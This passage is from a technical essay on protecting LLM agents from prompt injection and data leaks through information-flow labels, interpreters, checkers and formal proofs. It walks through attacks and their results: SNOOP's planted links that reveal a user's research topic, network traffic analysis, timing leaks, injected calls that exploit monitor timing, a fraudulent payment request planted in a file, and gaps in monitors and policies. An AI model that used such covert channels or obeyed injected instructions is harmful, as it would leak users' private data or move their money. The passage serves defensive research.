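Padding is practical in cryptography because the worst case is usually close to the normal case, and both are tiny fractions of a second. A model call may take two seconds, or a minute if the answer is long and the provider is busy. If the interpreter pads every call to 60 seconds, a plan with ten two-second calls takes ten minutes instead of 20 seconds. The padding also has to cover calls that the program skips. A loop that makes one call per email and allows for 200 emails must take 200 minutes even when the mailbox contains three. And if a call exceeds the limit, the interpreter has to cut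 it off and return an error value, because waiting for the answer would reveal the overrun.

Limiting the quarantined model to a few short answers narrows the range of running times, so padding adds less delay. Often the program can avoid padding by making its public calls first. In the opening example, moving the second fetch above the `if` stops the leak without adding delay. This reordering is possible whenever the later call does not need the result of the secret step.

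### Adding random delays

Random delays look like a cheaper option, but an attacker can average them out. Suppose one path through a program takes 5 ms longer than the other, and the interpreter adds random delays with a standard deviation of 50 ms. A single observation tells the attacker almost nothing. The average of *m* independent observations, however, has a standard error of

50 / √*m* ms.

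After 400 observations, the standard error of the average running time is 2.5 ms, half the gap between the two paths. An attacker who knows the expected average for each path and picks the nearer one is right about 84% of the time, rising to about 98% after 1,600 observations. Doubling the spread of the delays means the attacker needs four times as many observations for the same accuracy, but it doesn't limit what they can eventually learn.

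The secret must stay the same while the attacker collects data, which may not take long. An agent that checks a mailbox every 15 minutes runs 96 times a day, so 400 observations take just over four days. When the timing difference is a two-second model call, a single observation reveals it despite 50 ms of noise. Random delays would need a standard deviation of 20 seconds to make the attacker need 400 observations again.

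### Releasing requests on a schedule

Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, proposed predictive mitigation, which limits the total leak. A wrapper around the program holds back each output until the next slot in a schedule. If no output is ready when a slot comes, the schedule becomes slower.

In this example, the slots are two seconds apart at first, and the interval doubles after a miss:

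| Request | Ready after | Released after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 s | 2 s |
| Second | 3.1 s | 4 s |
| Third | 7.9 s | 10 s, because it missed the slot at 6 s |
| Fourth | 8.4 s | 14 s |

An observer learns that the third request was not ready at 6 seconds, but cannot tell whether it was ready at 6.1 or 9.9 seconds. As long as the program keeps up with the schedule, the release times reveal only that it has kept up.

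The total leak stays small because misses become rare. Suppose the slots start one second apart. The *k*-th miss cannot happen before second 2ᵏ − 1, so a day of 86,400 seconds can contain at most 16 misses. Each can fall on any of the 86,400 seconds, so the misses can leak at most about 16 × 16.4 ≈ 262 bits in a day. Without the schedule, the presence or absence of a request in each second could carry up to 86,400 bits.

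Askarov and colleagues showed that mitigators of this kind can keep leakage within any chosen bound, but they reduce performance. They could slow an agent severely. If the agent in the last example had nothing to send during an eight-hour night, it would miss 14 slots, and by morning the slots would be more than four and a half hours apart. The schedule could reset whenever the user gives the agent a new task, but then each task would leak additional information. The wrapper could also fill empty slots with dummy requests if they fetch a public page, which is harmless, but not if they send emails.

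Tallam and Miller do not propose predictive mitigation for CaMeL. Their closest remedy is a fixed sequence and timing for tool calls, which would have to be slow enough from the start for the slowest call.

An interpreter with labels could in principle apply a schedule only where the time depends on a secret. *Language-based control and mitigation of timing channels* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2012) presents a programming language along these lines, in which programs that pass the type checker provably leak only a bounded amount through external timing. The method also covers hardware effects such as instruction caches, under explicit assumptions about the hardware. An agent spends much of its time waiting for remote models and websites, whose timing is harder to describe in such assumptions. Timing has needed separate treatment even in seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel. Cock,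 Ge and colleagues collected 2,000 hours of observations on it because they considered timing channels still beyond the reach of formal analysis.

### What a network observer can infer

An internet provider can usually see which sites an agent contacts, when and in what order, and how much data passes, even if encryption hides the pages. A research agent that visits the websites of clinics and patient forums therefore reveals a good deal about the user's question.

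Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, tested how well an observer could reconstruct the question given to an agent from its network traffic. The agents visited about 70 to 140 sites per query. The attacker gave a language model five examples of questions with the resulting traffic, then asked it to infer the question behind new traffic. GPT-4 scored each reconstruction from 0 to 1. Reconstructions for GPT Researcher, a widely used agent, averaged 0.77 for the question's purpose and 0.52 for its specific subject matter. Those for two other agents scored 0.54 and 0.57 for purpose.

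Each test used only 20 questions, and GPT Researcher's score for purpose fell to 0.59 on another set of questions. The attack also assumes that the user has no VPN and that site names are visible. Within those limits, the results show that running an agent on one's own computer does not keep its research private. Over several sessions, Jeong and colleagues recovered up to 19 of 32 personal traits of invented users. Defences that restricted the choice of sites or added decoy traffic made the attacks 29% less effective on average.

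An agent interpreter would probably not prevent the sites a program visits from revealing the user's request. If the user asks about a disease, the planning model writes its name into the program as an unmarked constant. The program may then satisfy noninterference for everything marked S and still reveal the request. A fixed plan might reveal less if it visits fewer sites than a research agent that keeps choosing new ones as it reads.

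### An attacker who offers the choices

A website's operator can learn more by controlling which choices the agent faces. The SNOOP attack in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea. The attacker places an innocent-looking link to "additional references" on a page that the agent is likely to read. The link leads to the attacker's site, which offers several topics.

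In one example, the user wants to know why influenza can be more dangerous than COVID-19 for children. The site first offers "Clinical Outcomes" and "Biological Mechanisms", and the agent chooses "Biological Mechanisms". The site then offers "Immune Response" and "Pathogenesis", and the agent chooses "Immune Response". The attacker never sees the question but learns part of what the agent is researching from two ordinary requests. This is an implicit flow in which the model's choice takes the place of an `if` statement in a program.

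Liang and colleagues compared six ways of inferring the agent's interest from its requests. There were four possible topics, so guessing at random would be right 25% of the time.

| What the attacker observes | Trials with a signal | Correct, when there was a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Which link the agent requests | 98.7% | 93.8% |
| Whether an optional request arrives, over two rounds | 95.8% | 89.6% |
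| How many times the agent requests the next item | 90.2% | 73.5% |
| The order of several requests | 94.1% | 67.9% |
| How much data the agent requests | 41.5% | 62.4% |
| How long the agent waits before continuing | 87.3% | 58.6% |

Timing was the least accurate signal, and counting was much less accurate than choice. But the model had to produce these signals by following instructions on the page. To send the timing signal, for example, it had to wait until the item it wanted became available. In an interpreter, ordinary code runs the loop, so a program that fetches a page eleven times normally produces eleven requests. A two-second model call also causes a delay whether or not anyone follows instructions. The low scores are therefore no evidence that loop counts and timing are safe in interpreters.

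The full SNOOP attack narrows the subject step by step, and it repeats a question or goes back a level when the agent does not respond. Liang and colleagues tried it on four agents, including OpenAI's Codex, each with three models. The tasks were 500 questions from the StackExchange forums and 378 turns of conversation by 26 personas. The attack obtained usable choices in 94% of the StackExchange trials and 83% of the conversation trials. Its F1 score was 0.89 for recovering the concepts in the StackExchange questions and 0.80 for facts about the personas. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if most guesses are right and most of the true items are among them.

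The 0.89 score excludes trials without usable choices. With those counted as zero, the score was 0.81 for Codex with GPT-5.5. When Liang and colleagues replaced that agent's choices with random ones, the score fell to 0.10, so the information came from the choices. The set-up favoured the attacker, because the researchers put their links on 2,600 pages that agents had opened early in trial runs. A real attacker would have to get a link onto a page that the victim's agent will read.

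Four existing defences lowered the scores by at most 0.03. One was the researchers' own implementation of FIDES, which treated the user's question and private context as confidential. The result is consistent with the limits of explicit secrecy, because the agent copies the chosen address from the attacker's page and the address itself contains nothing confidential.

Liang and colleagues did not test CaMeL. A CaMeL-style program that follows links might look like this:

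```
links = read_links(page)
best = ask_quarantined("Which link covers immune response in children?", links)
fetch(best)
```

`best` has the label U from the page but not S, because the planning model wrote the question. A rule against revealing secrets would therefore allow the fetch, and the attacker would learn the topic. If the program also gave the quarantined model the child's medical record, labelled S, `best` would carry S and the interpreter would refuse the fetch. So labels can protect private data that influences the choice, but they don't protect the user's request unless it is also labelled S, and then the agent could fetch almost nothing.

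Liang and colleagues' own defence is to download every linked page, whatever the user wants, and let the agent choose among the local copies. When it later needs other pages, it mixes those requests with randomly chosen ones. The first step is easy to write as a program:

```
pages = []
for link in links: pages.append(fetch(link))
answer = ask_quarantined("What do these say about immune response?", pages)
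```

The site now receives the same requests for any question. (The page's author controls the length of the list, so the program also needs a limit that does not depend on the question.)

The complete defence lowered SNOOP's score on StackExchange from 0.89 to 0.39. It raised the number of pages fetched per question from 6.5 to 27.9, and the models took about 1.3 times as long. The attacker still found 91% of the true concepts, but only 29% of its guesses were right, because most came from decoys. Repetition may weaken this protection, as it weakens random delays, because a user's real interests recur from week to week and randomly chosen decoys mostly do not.

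## Can an interpreter be proved free of these leaks?

Garby and colleagues proved that a program in their language, LLMbda, cannot leak a secret into a public result except by whether the program finishes. The proof covers every program in the language, including code a model writes during the run. They checked it in Lean, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs. The interpreter is also written in Lean, so the theorems apply to the same code that calls the model.

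### How labels move through a program

LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs do almost everything by calling functions. When a program calls a function, that function's label becomes the program-counter label while its body runs. This rule also covers branches, because a conditional in LLMbda is shorthand for choosing one of two functions and calling it. In `if n >= 8 then a else b`, the chosen function inherits S from `n`, so the result is marked S whichever way the test goes, and a skipped assignment cannot leave an old label in place.

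A program's conversation with a model has a label that combines the labels of all the messages the program has sent. The program can add a message, receive a reply, clear the conversation, or work on a temporary copy, which LLMbda calls a fork.

Forks let a programmer write the quarantined model as an ordinary library function. The function copies the conversation, clears the copy, prompts the model there, keeps the answer and discards the copy. If the prompt contained a stranger's email, the answer is marked U but the main conversation is not. CaMeL and FIDES build this separation into their architecture, whereas an LLMbda programmer can rearrange it without a new proof.

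When a reply contains code, the interpreter runs it with the conversation's label as the program-counter label. So if the conversation contains a stranger's email, every value the code computes is marked U, even a constant. The proof doesn't depend on how the interpreter turns replies into code, so it holds even if an attacker finds text that the parser reads in an unexpected way.

Programs can also test labels, and in a careless design the results can leak secrets. Suppose a value has the label S in one run and both U and S in another, depending on a secret. A test of whether the value has no label beyond S succeeds in the first run and fails in the second. LLMbda gives the result the label named in the test, here S, so a public observer does not see it.

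### Why a secret branch may not change a public conversation

The program that asks a model to remember a value looks like this in the notation of the earlier examples, with `secret` marked S:

```
ask("Remember this: x = false")
if secret: ask("Set x = true")
answer = ask("What is x?")
```

If `secret` is true, the interpreter stops at the second line with this error:

```
send: pc ["S"] does not flow to conversation label []
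```

Here `pc` is the program-counter label, and the empty brackets mean that the conversation has no marks.

This applies the no-high-upgrade rule to a conversation. If the interpreter marked the conversation S instead of stopping, the answer would still be public whenever `secret` was false.

LLMbda therefore requires pc ⊑ ℓ(C) before a program may send a message, where ℓ(C) is the conversation's label. The message's own label may still raise the conversation's label. This is safe because the condition on pc ensures that the decision to send does not depend on anything hidden from people who may read the conversation. To repair the example, the programmer can label the first message S. The conversation then has the label S in both runs, so the program may send the second message, and the answer is secret either way.

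The requirement also applies inside a fork. One of the programs with a timing leak requested a summary from the quarantined model only if `n` was 8 or more. LLMbda would stop that program at the request unless the conversation already had the mark S.

### The theorem

Noninterference compares two runs that differ only in what an observer may not see. In LLMbda, a label *m* describes the observer, who sees every value whose marks all appear in *m*. An observer with the empty label sees only unmarked values, and one with the label U also sees untrusted values. The notation C₀ ∼ₘ C₁ means that two conversations look the same to the observer described by *m*, and e₀ ∼ₘ e₁ means the same for two programs, including the data in them.

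Language models can reply differently each time, so a program has a range of possible results, each with a probability. The notation ⟦C, e⟧ₘ stands for these probabilities as the observer sees them. They may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the program does not finish because it runs forever, crashes or fails a policy check.

The theorem is called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. For every observer *m* and every starting program-counter label,

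C₀ ∼ₘ C₁ and e₀ ∼ₘ e₁ together imply ⟦C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦C₁, e₁⟧ₘ,

where ⌣ means "is compatible with". In words, changing the hidden data may change how often the program finishes, but may not otherwise change the probabilities of what the observer sees. The abstract of the first version that Garby and colleagues published, in February 2026, announced termination-insensitive noninterference without mentioning probability.

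Two sets of probabilities μ and ν are compatible if some third set ω is at least as large as both for every result and still adds up to no more than 1:

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every result q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1.

Take a program that asks a model for a fair coin toss and crashes if the coin shows tails and a secret is true:

```
coin = ask("Toss a fair coin")
if coin == "tails" and secret: crash()
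show(coin)
```

| Outcome | Secret is false | Secret is true | ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| tails | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| does not finish | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two columns are compatible, because the program would behave identically under both secrets if the crashing runs had finished with "tails". The theorem rules out a program that always finishes and shows heads 80% of the time under one secret and 30% under the other. For that program, ω would have to be at least 0.8 for heads and 0.7 for tails, which adds up to 1.5.

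Garby and colleagues first tried a simpler definition, which required equal probabilities among the runs that finish. That definition does not work for the coin program, where heads has a probability of 0.5 among finished runs under one secret and 1 under the other, even though the secret controls only whether the program crashes.

They derived the final definition using a general method for turning strict information-flow properties into termination-insensitive ones, from Hunt, Sands and Stucki's *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (2022). They then found that Smith and Alpízar's *Non-termination and secure information flow* (2011) had proposed essentially the same property for a small language with random assignments. The property reduces to ordinary termination-insensitive noninterference when the model's replies are fixed, and it requires the two sets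 of probabilities to be equal when the program always finishes.

### How much a failure to finish can reveal

Compatibility also limits how far the visible results can differ. Let div(μ) be the probability of not finishing under μ, and measure the difference between the two sets of results by

Δ(μ, ν) = ½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)|.

The bound is then

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2.

The bound follows from the definition. For any two numbers, |a − b| = 2 max(a, b) − a − b. Because ω is at least as large as both μ and ν, the larger values add up to at most 1. The absolute differences therefore add up to at most 2 − (1 − div(μ)) − (1 − div(ν)) = div(μ) + div(ν), and halving this gives the bound. In the coin example, both sides are 0.25.

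This measure covers only results that appear. An observer who can also tell that a program failed has one more outcome to compare, which raises the limit to the larger of the two failure probabilities, or 0.5 for the coin program. An observer guessing between two equally likely secrets would be right 75% of the time, compared with 50% without watching the program.

The bound is weak for programs whose failures depend heavily on the secret. The program that asks a model to remember `x` always finishes if the secret is false and never finishes if it is true, assuming the model and the network work. The average is 0.5, and an observer who notices the stop learns the secret for certain.

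Repetition weakens the bound too. If a program fails 1% of the time under one secret and never under the other, a single run reveals very little. But in 100 independent runs, the chance of at least one failure under the first secret is about 63%, and one failure is enough to identify that secret. The theorem applies to repeated runs only if the loop that starts them is also an LLMbda program.

### Skipping the secret parts

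To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues needed a suitable ω for every program and every pair of secrets. Smith and Alpízar had found one for their small language by "stripping" the program before it runs, which removes the parts that depend on secrets. Stripping does not work for an agent, because a model writes much of the agent's code during the run.

Garby and colleagues instead defined a second way of running a program, used only in the proof. As soon as a computation acquires a label that the observer may not see, this version skips the computation and returns an empty value. In the coin program, it skips the test of the secret and the crash that depends on it, so it finishes with heads half the time and tails half the time. These are the values of ω in the table.

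The argument has three steps. Skipping hidden work can only make a program finish more often, so the probability of each visible result is at least as high as in a normal run. The skipping version also behaves identically for any two inputs that look the same to the observer, because it never computes with what differs between them. Finally, its probabilities add up to no more than 1. If μ₀ and μ₁ are the real probabilities and ω₀ and ω₁ those of the skipping version, this gives

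μ₀ ≤ ω₀ = ω₁ ≥ μ₁.

The full definition of the skipping version has 76 rules. The proof checker is valuable because a mistake in any of them could leave a leak like those in CaMeL's interpreter.

### From the theorem to the running program

A proof about a language's definition does not rule out bugs in its interpreter. Garby and colleagues solved much of this problem by proving another theorem, which links the interpreter to the probabilities in the definition.

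If a book fixes in advance a reply for every conversation the program could have, at every point where it could ask for one, the interpreter is an ordinary function that always gives the same result. If each reply in the book is an independent random draw from the model's distribution, the interpreter's results have exactly the probabilities that the language's rules assign to them. For example, a program might ask for two tosses of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, each in its own fork, and count the heads. The random book and the language's rules both give probabilities of 0.49 for no heads, 0.42 for one and 0.09 for two.

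The theorem assumes that the distribution of the model's replies depends only on the text of the conversation. A provider could break this assumption by carrying information from one conversation to the next, for instance by giving the model a memory of discarded forks. The proof also does not cover the code that makes the network call, and the finished program relies on Lean's compiler being correct. Even so, much less has to be trusted than in CaMeL, whose label rules are defined only in its Python code.

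*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system from Amazon that gives each program unforgeable tokens for the files, network access and other resources it may use. Its theorems, also proved in Lean, show for example that when an agent starts a child agent, the child receives no more authority than its parent has. The paper also lists what each proof assumes, for instance that the build process prevents programs from forging tokens, which no theorem covers. These guarantees concern which actions an agent may take. A program with permission to read a secret and to fetch a page could still reveal the secret by using it to decide whether to fetch the page, so *L3M* adds a separate design rule that no process may both read private data and send it.

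### Rehearsing on an invented account

The theorem covers a retry loop written in LLMbda, but a single error that depends on a stranger's file would make every later plan untrusted. Garby and colleagues avoided this in their banking agent, RANDORI, by letting the planning model make its mistakes on artificial data.

| | Rehearsal | Real run |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | Returns the same placeholder sentence for every file | Returns the file's contents, marked as untrusted |
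| `send_money` | Changes nothing | Makes the payment if the labels satisfy the policy |
| A label that breaks a rule | Causes no error | Stops the program |
| Any other error | Goes back to the planning model | Ends the run |

The artificial account contains no secrets and nothing written by a stranger, so the planning model can read the full text of every error. This would not hold if a developer built the artificial account by lightly editing the user's real one. After a failed rehearsal, the loop adds the error to the planning model's instructions, and the model writes another draft.

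When a draft works, or the attempts run out, the agent asks the planning model for a final version in the same conversation. It tells the model not to reuse names from the artificial data and to have the quarantined model find the right payment from a description. The interpreter checks that the final version parses but does not try it out first. The program that handles the real account has therefore never run before, although it usually resembles a draft that has.

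The rehearsal cannot show how real data will behave. Consider this plan:

```
bill = read_file("bill.txt")
amount = ask_quarantined("What is the amount due?", bill)
send_money(to=landlord, amount=number(amount))
```

In the rehearsal, `bill` is a placeholder with no amount, so the planning model can test how its program handles a missing number but not how it handles the real bill, which might give two amounts or use a comma as the decimal point.

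Label errors are easier to avoid. If a plan takes an account number from a file and passes it to `send_money` without endorsement, the rehearsal succeeds but the real run stops. Garby and colleagues write that their agent will not get stuck during a live run. This seems too optimistic, since they also discuss such late failures as something to improve. They propose simulating label checks in the rehearsal, so that these failures would appear there as errors the planning model could fix.

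A failure in the real run can still reveal a bit of information about the real data. But RANDORI does not send the error to the planning model or try again, so a retry loop cannot extract more bits. This also means that some tasks end unfinished.

### Endorsement

Endorsement in LLMbda removes the mark U from a value but leaves S in place, so a password with both marks keeps S after a program endorses it. More generally, the programmer names a target label, and the result takes its trust from the target and its secrecy from the original value. The interpreter then adds the program-counter label.

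Because endorsement deliberately lets untrusted data influence trusted results, the original theorem no longer holds for every observer. Garby and colleagues proved that it still holds for every observer who may see all untrusted data. To such an observer the mark U hides nothing, so removing it reveals nothing. Endorsement therefore cannot turn a secret into a public value, whatever the attacker puts in the untrusted data and however often the program endorses it. (As before, this excludes what the observer learns from a program that does not finish.)

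The theorem does not stop a program from sending the user's money to a thief whose account number it has endorsed. The program-counter label gives some protection. Code that a model writes after reading a stranger's email runs with the mark U, and anything that code endorses is immediately marked U again. But if a program endorses the email's text and then asks a model to write code based on it, that code runs as trusted and its own endorsements take effect. To stop such chains of endorsements, Garby and colleagues suggest an extra mark for endorsed values and a library function that refuses to endorse a value with that mark. They have not proved exactly what this guarantees.

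Endorsement is easiest to justify when there are only a few possible answers. This program sorts an email into one of four categories:

```
tags = ["complaint", "order", "question", "other"]
answer = ask_quarantined("Which category fits?", mail)
copy = endorse(answer)
tag = copy if copy in tags else answer
```

An answer on the list becomes trusted, and any other answer keeps the mark U. The endorsement has to come before the test `answer in tags`. Otherwise the test would depend on untrusted data, so the branch would run with the mark U and an endorsement inside it would have no effect.

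An answer chosen from a fixed list of *n* can leak at most log₂ *n* bits, which is two bits for the four answers here. The attacker can also cause an answer that is not on the list. If a later policy check then stops the program, there are five possible outcomes and the limit is about 2.3 bits. Garby and colleagues leave a formal proof of the log₂ *n* limit to future work. The list must be fixed, because an attacker who could add to it could pass any text through. The limit applies to each endorsement separately, so sorting ten emails could pass 20 bits.

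This method does not work for most of what RANDORI endorses, because account numbers and payment amounts have too many possible values for a short list. RANDORI endorses them on the grounds that the user, by asking the agent to pay the bill in a particular file, has chosen to trust that file. The only attack that succeeded against RANDORI exploited this trust by replacing the file's contents with a fraudulent payment request. The language does not prevent a planning model from endorsing more than the user intended, although the model decides what to endorse before the agent reads any untrusted data.

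### Outside the proof

The theorem covers tools only when they are part of an LLMbda program. In the banking tests, the whole account is a record inside the program, and `send_money` adds an entry to that record. Separate software copies the record back into the benchmark when the program ends, so nobody outside can see a payment while the program is still running.

A real agent sends its requests one by one, but the theorem compares only final results. It therefore would not rule out the earlier loop that revealed `n` by the number of fetches it made before the interpreter stopped it. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that they need a better model of external tools. That model would have to cover outputs during a run, as Askarov and colleagues' definition does.

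The company that hosts the model also receives messages during the run, including those marked S. The theorem does not count the company as an observer, so a user who wants to hide secrets from it needs a different model or a different proof.

The theorem also excludes running time, and an example from Dongol shows that this exclusion can determine whether an agent counts as secure. A user approves the exact text of a reply, and the monitor allows the agent to send that text once. A planted instruction makes the agent try to send a private value first. If the value differs from the approved text, the monitor blocks it and the reply goes out as planned. If the two are identical, the monitor allows the injected call, which sends the same text one step early, and then blocks the planned one. The recipient gets the same message either way, but its timing reveals whether the private value matches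 the approved text. Dongol proved this agent secure against an attacker who sees the messages and their order, but insecure against one who also sees when each step happens.

Dongol also proved a more general result that does not rely on tracking values. If the monitor responds to the agent's first read of untrusted data by permanently withdrawing every tool that an injection could call, then every plan is secure by his definition against an attacker who sees only messages and their order. The result assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the model's decision to obey does not depend on a secret or on the monitor's responses. If the withdrawn tools include sending email, the agent can no longer answer an email it has just read. Dongol points out that a monitor that refused every call would also meet his definition, so his proofs do not show that an agent is useful.

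Finally, an interpreter can enforce only the labels and policies that people give it. If a developer forgets to mark a source of strangers' messages as untrusted, the interpreter will treat those messages as trusted, and the theorem will still hold. Policies can have similar gaps. In RANDORI, `send_money` requires a trusted recipient, but the published policy for `schedule_transaction`, which arranges a future payment, requires only a trusted amount, so a program could schedule a payment to an account number from a stranger's file without endorsing it. Garby and colleagues deliberately kept these policies simpler than CaMeL's because RANDORI is a proof of concept, but a developer who reused them would have the same gap despite the proof.

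## What is gained by checking the program before it runs?

CaMeL's interpreter missed the leak in the balance program because it cannot label an assignment that the run skips. A checker that reads the whole program in advance can, because it examines both sides of every `if`:

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > 1000: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(to=stranger, body="hello")
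```

The checker has no balance to test, so at each `if` it allows for both outcomes. A variable that the `if` may change gets the marks it would have on either side, together with the marks of the condition:

ℓ(x) after the `if` = ℓ₁(x) ∪ ℓ₂(x) ∪ ℓ(condition),

where ℓ₁(x) and ℓ₂(x) are the labels of x with and without the assignment. After the third line `tmp` has the mark S, whatever the balance. The fourth line passes the mark to `rich`, so the last line would send an email under a condition marked S, and the checker rejects the program.

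This rejection reveals nothing about the balance, because the checker uses only the program's text, the labels of its inputs and the policy. The verdict is therefore the same for every balance, and a single possible outcome carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

Some honest programs benefit too. The no-high-upgrade rule stopped the greeting program whenever the balance was high. A checker can give `greeting` the mark S in advance and accept the program for every balance, since only the user reads the greeting. Other honest programs lose:

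```
if "Bob" in contacts: addr = contacts["Bob"]
else: addr = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", mail)
send_email(to=addr, body=minutes)
```

If Bob is in the user's contacts, a run-time monitor that requires a trusted recipient allows the email. A checker must also account for the other branch, so it marks `addr` as U and rejects the program every time.

The larger gain is that the planning model can read the whole error message and try again without receiving any information about the data. A run-time error may quote a stranger's email, but a checker's message contains only the planning model's own code and the names of labels, for example "line 5 sends an email under a condition that depends on `balance`".

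This holds under two conditions. First, the planning model must not have read secret or untrusted data before it wrote the program. Otherwise the program's text may depend on that data, and an attacker who controls the planning model could use the checker's messages to search for a harmful program that passes. Second, the labels must be fixed in advance. For example, whether Bob may read the newest file in a folder depends on which file is newest. If the checker looked this up, its refusal would leak the answer, as the interpreter's refusal does at run time.

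Four recent systems check programs in advance, and this desk program shows how they differ:

```
fetch("news")
n = get_desk_number()
if n >= 8: fetch("weather")
```

The desk number is marked S, and `fetch` must not depend on anything secret. CaMeL in STRICT mode would fetch the news and then stop with a refusal only if `n` is 8 or more.

### One plan and no second attempt

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a system of the same name in which the planning model writes a complete plan as a list of steps. Each step is one of six kinds: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query the quarantined model, display something, branch, or loop. A checker goes through the list with a program-counter label before any tool runs.

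| Step | Program-counter label | Label of the step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fetch("news")` | neither | neither | Passes |
| `n = get_desk_number()` | neither | neither | Passes, and `n` gets S because the tool returns private data |
| `if n >= 8` | S inside both branches | | The checker examines both branches |
| `fetch("weather")` | S | S | Violates the policy for `fetch` |

SPA rejects the whole plan, so even the harmless first fetch does not run. This also prevents half-finished tasks, such as a plan that pays two invoices before the policy blocks the third step.

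The checker also marks the body of a loop over a secret list as S, so it rejects a public call there whether the list has eleven items or none. The counting program's request for `news-0`, which CaMeL failed to block because the loop body never ran, has no equivalent in SPA.

An administrator can also label the user's request. Every constant in the plan inherits that label, so a confidential request about a disease can't end up in a web address. An agent restricted this way could fetch very little, as with other systems.

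SPA doesn't return the verdict to the planning model. A rejected plan ends the request, and so does a plan with a syntax error. Girrens and Wang want to prevent the planning model from revising an unsafe plan until the checker accepts it. This seems stricter than secrecy requires, since the verdict contains nothing from the data, but it makes sense if the checker has gaps, because repeated attempts would tend to find them. The restriction also matters if the planning model has read something hostile. In SPA's ordinary mode, the model reads the names and descriptions of the installed tools, which a malicious tool's author may have written. In a second mode, it doesn't see them. It writes a plan for imaginary tools that would suit the request, and other software then looks for installed tools that match.

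The checker does have gaps. This plan passes:

```
record = get_staff_record()
floor = ask_quarantined("Which floor is this desk on?", record["desk"])
fetch("news")
```

The last line has no marks and is outside any branch. But if the record has no entry for a desk, the interpreter ends the run at the second line, so the website receives no request. The plan can turn this failure into an ordinary branch by first testing whether the entry exists, but it isn't required to.

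The display step leaves another gap. If a plan tries to display an item to readers who aren't allowed to see it, SPA replaces the item with a redaction marker instead of rejecting the plan. As Girrens and Wang's algorithms are written, a loop that displays each of the user's private payments in a shared channel produces one marker per payment, so everyone in the channel can count the payments.

SPA also stores results for later requests. It shows the planning model only a description of each result, which an earlier planning call wrote before the data arrived. However, SPA saves results only after a successful run, so at the user's next request the planning model can tell whether the previous one failed. This works like a retry loop, but more slowly, because the user has to make each new request.

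### Rules about the order of events

CaMeLoT keeps CaMeL's Python and adds a check before the interpreter starts. Nikolaou and colleagues convert the plan into a finite-state machine, in which each state is a point in the program and each arrow is a possible next step. A model checker called nuXmv then searches all the paths for one that breaks a rule. The rules are formulas in temporal logic, where AG means "at every point on every path" and AF means "sooner or later on every path". For example,

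AG(call_fetch ⇒ url_trusted)

requires every fetch to use a trusted address.

The desk program satisfies this rule because both addresses are constants. The state machine omits branch conditions, so `if n >= 8` becomes a free choice between two paths. CaMeLoT also leaves secrecy to CaMeL, since who may read a value is often unknown until the program runs. CaMeLoT therefore accepts the desk program, and CaMeL's run-time refusal still depends on `n`.

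Could a developer write a temporal rule that catches the leak? One candidate says that at every point, either all continuations make another fetch or none does:

AG(AF(call_fetch) ∨ AG(¬call_fetch)).

The desk program breaks this rule at the `if`, where one continuation fetches the weather and the other fetches nothing. But if the program fetches the news last, every continuation from the `if` contains a fetch, and the rule accepts the program even though the site still receives either one request or two. Checking noninterference requires comparing two runs, and a formula of this kind cannot match the calls on one path with those on another. The rule would also reject branches on public data, because the state machine contains no conditions to distinguish them from branches on secret data.

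Temporal rules are better suited to controlling the order of events. In Nikolaou and colleagues' main example, an agent in a security team may disconnect a computer from the network only after it has requested approval. CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time and have no natural way to express this. If a plan lacks the request, nuXmv returns a path that breaks the rule, and CaMeLoT turns the path into a message for the planning model, which can add the missing step. The path consists of tool names and trust marks, so the message contains no text from an email or an alert. The cycle repeats until the plan passes or the agent runs out of repair attempts.

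The approved plan in that example requests approval, then disconnects the computer on the next line without testing the answer. This satisfies the rule, which only requires the request. nuXmv would treat a plan with `if approved` the same as one with `if not approved`, since both conditions disappear. The plan is therefore safe only if the approval tool stops the program with a run-time failure when the answer is no.

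### Types that limit what a program can do

A type describes what kind of value an expression produces, such as a number or a piece of text. In Haskell, types also describe effects, such as writing a file. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, use these types in ELBA, a Haskell agent system.

In ELBA an agent is an ordinary function. A programmer gives it a prompt, a list of permitted operations and the type of result required. A language model writes a Haskell program, which runs only if the type checker accepts it. Otherwise, the checker returns an error for the model to fix. If the required type is a whole number, the program can calculate but can't access files or the network, so a program that would delete everything on the server fails the check.

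Types can also control where data comes from. In Zhou and colleagues' example, an agent compiles a bibliography from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The operation that writes to the bibliography file accepts only values of type `Trusted Bib`, and only the operation that fetches an entry from DBLP can create one. A program that tries to write an invented reference therefore fails the check. The model can still sort and filter the genuine entries freely.

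Secrecy is different because ELBA relies on LIO, which checks labels at run time. The desk program passes the type checker, since it uses only permitted operations. LIO keeps one current label for the whole computation and raises it whenever the program reads something. Reading `n` raises the label to S. If `n` is 8 or more, the program tries to fetch the weather and LIO stops it; otherwise the program finishes. Anyone who can observe whether the program failed learns one bit, as with CaMeL. ELBA at least doesn't ask the model for another program after a run-time error, because it retries only when the type checker rejects a program, before any tool has run.

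If the program read `n` before the first fetch, LIO would refuse the fetch for every `n`. This is safe but makes most tasks impossible, so programs process secrets in a separate block that returns a sealed value and leaves the current label outside the block unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds when a model writes some of the code. Their proof replaces each call to an agent with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the answer and runs it. LIO's own guarantee comes from earlier work. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (2012) claims noninterference for the library, and *LWeb* (2019) gives a computer-checked proof of termination-insensitive noninterference. Zhou and colleagues' proof transfers this guarantee but can't strengthen it, so the guarantee still doesn't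 cover what an observer learns from a failed run.

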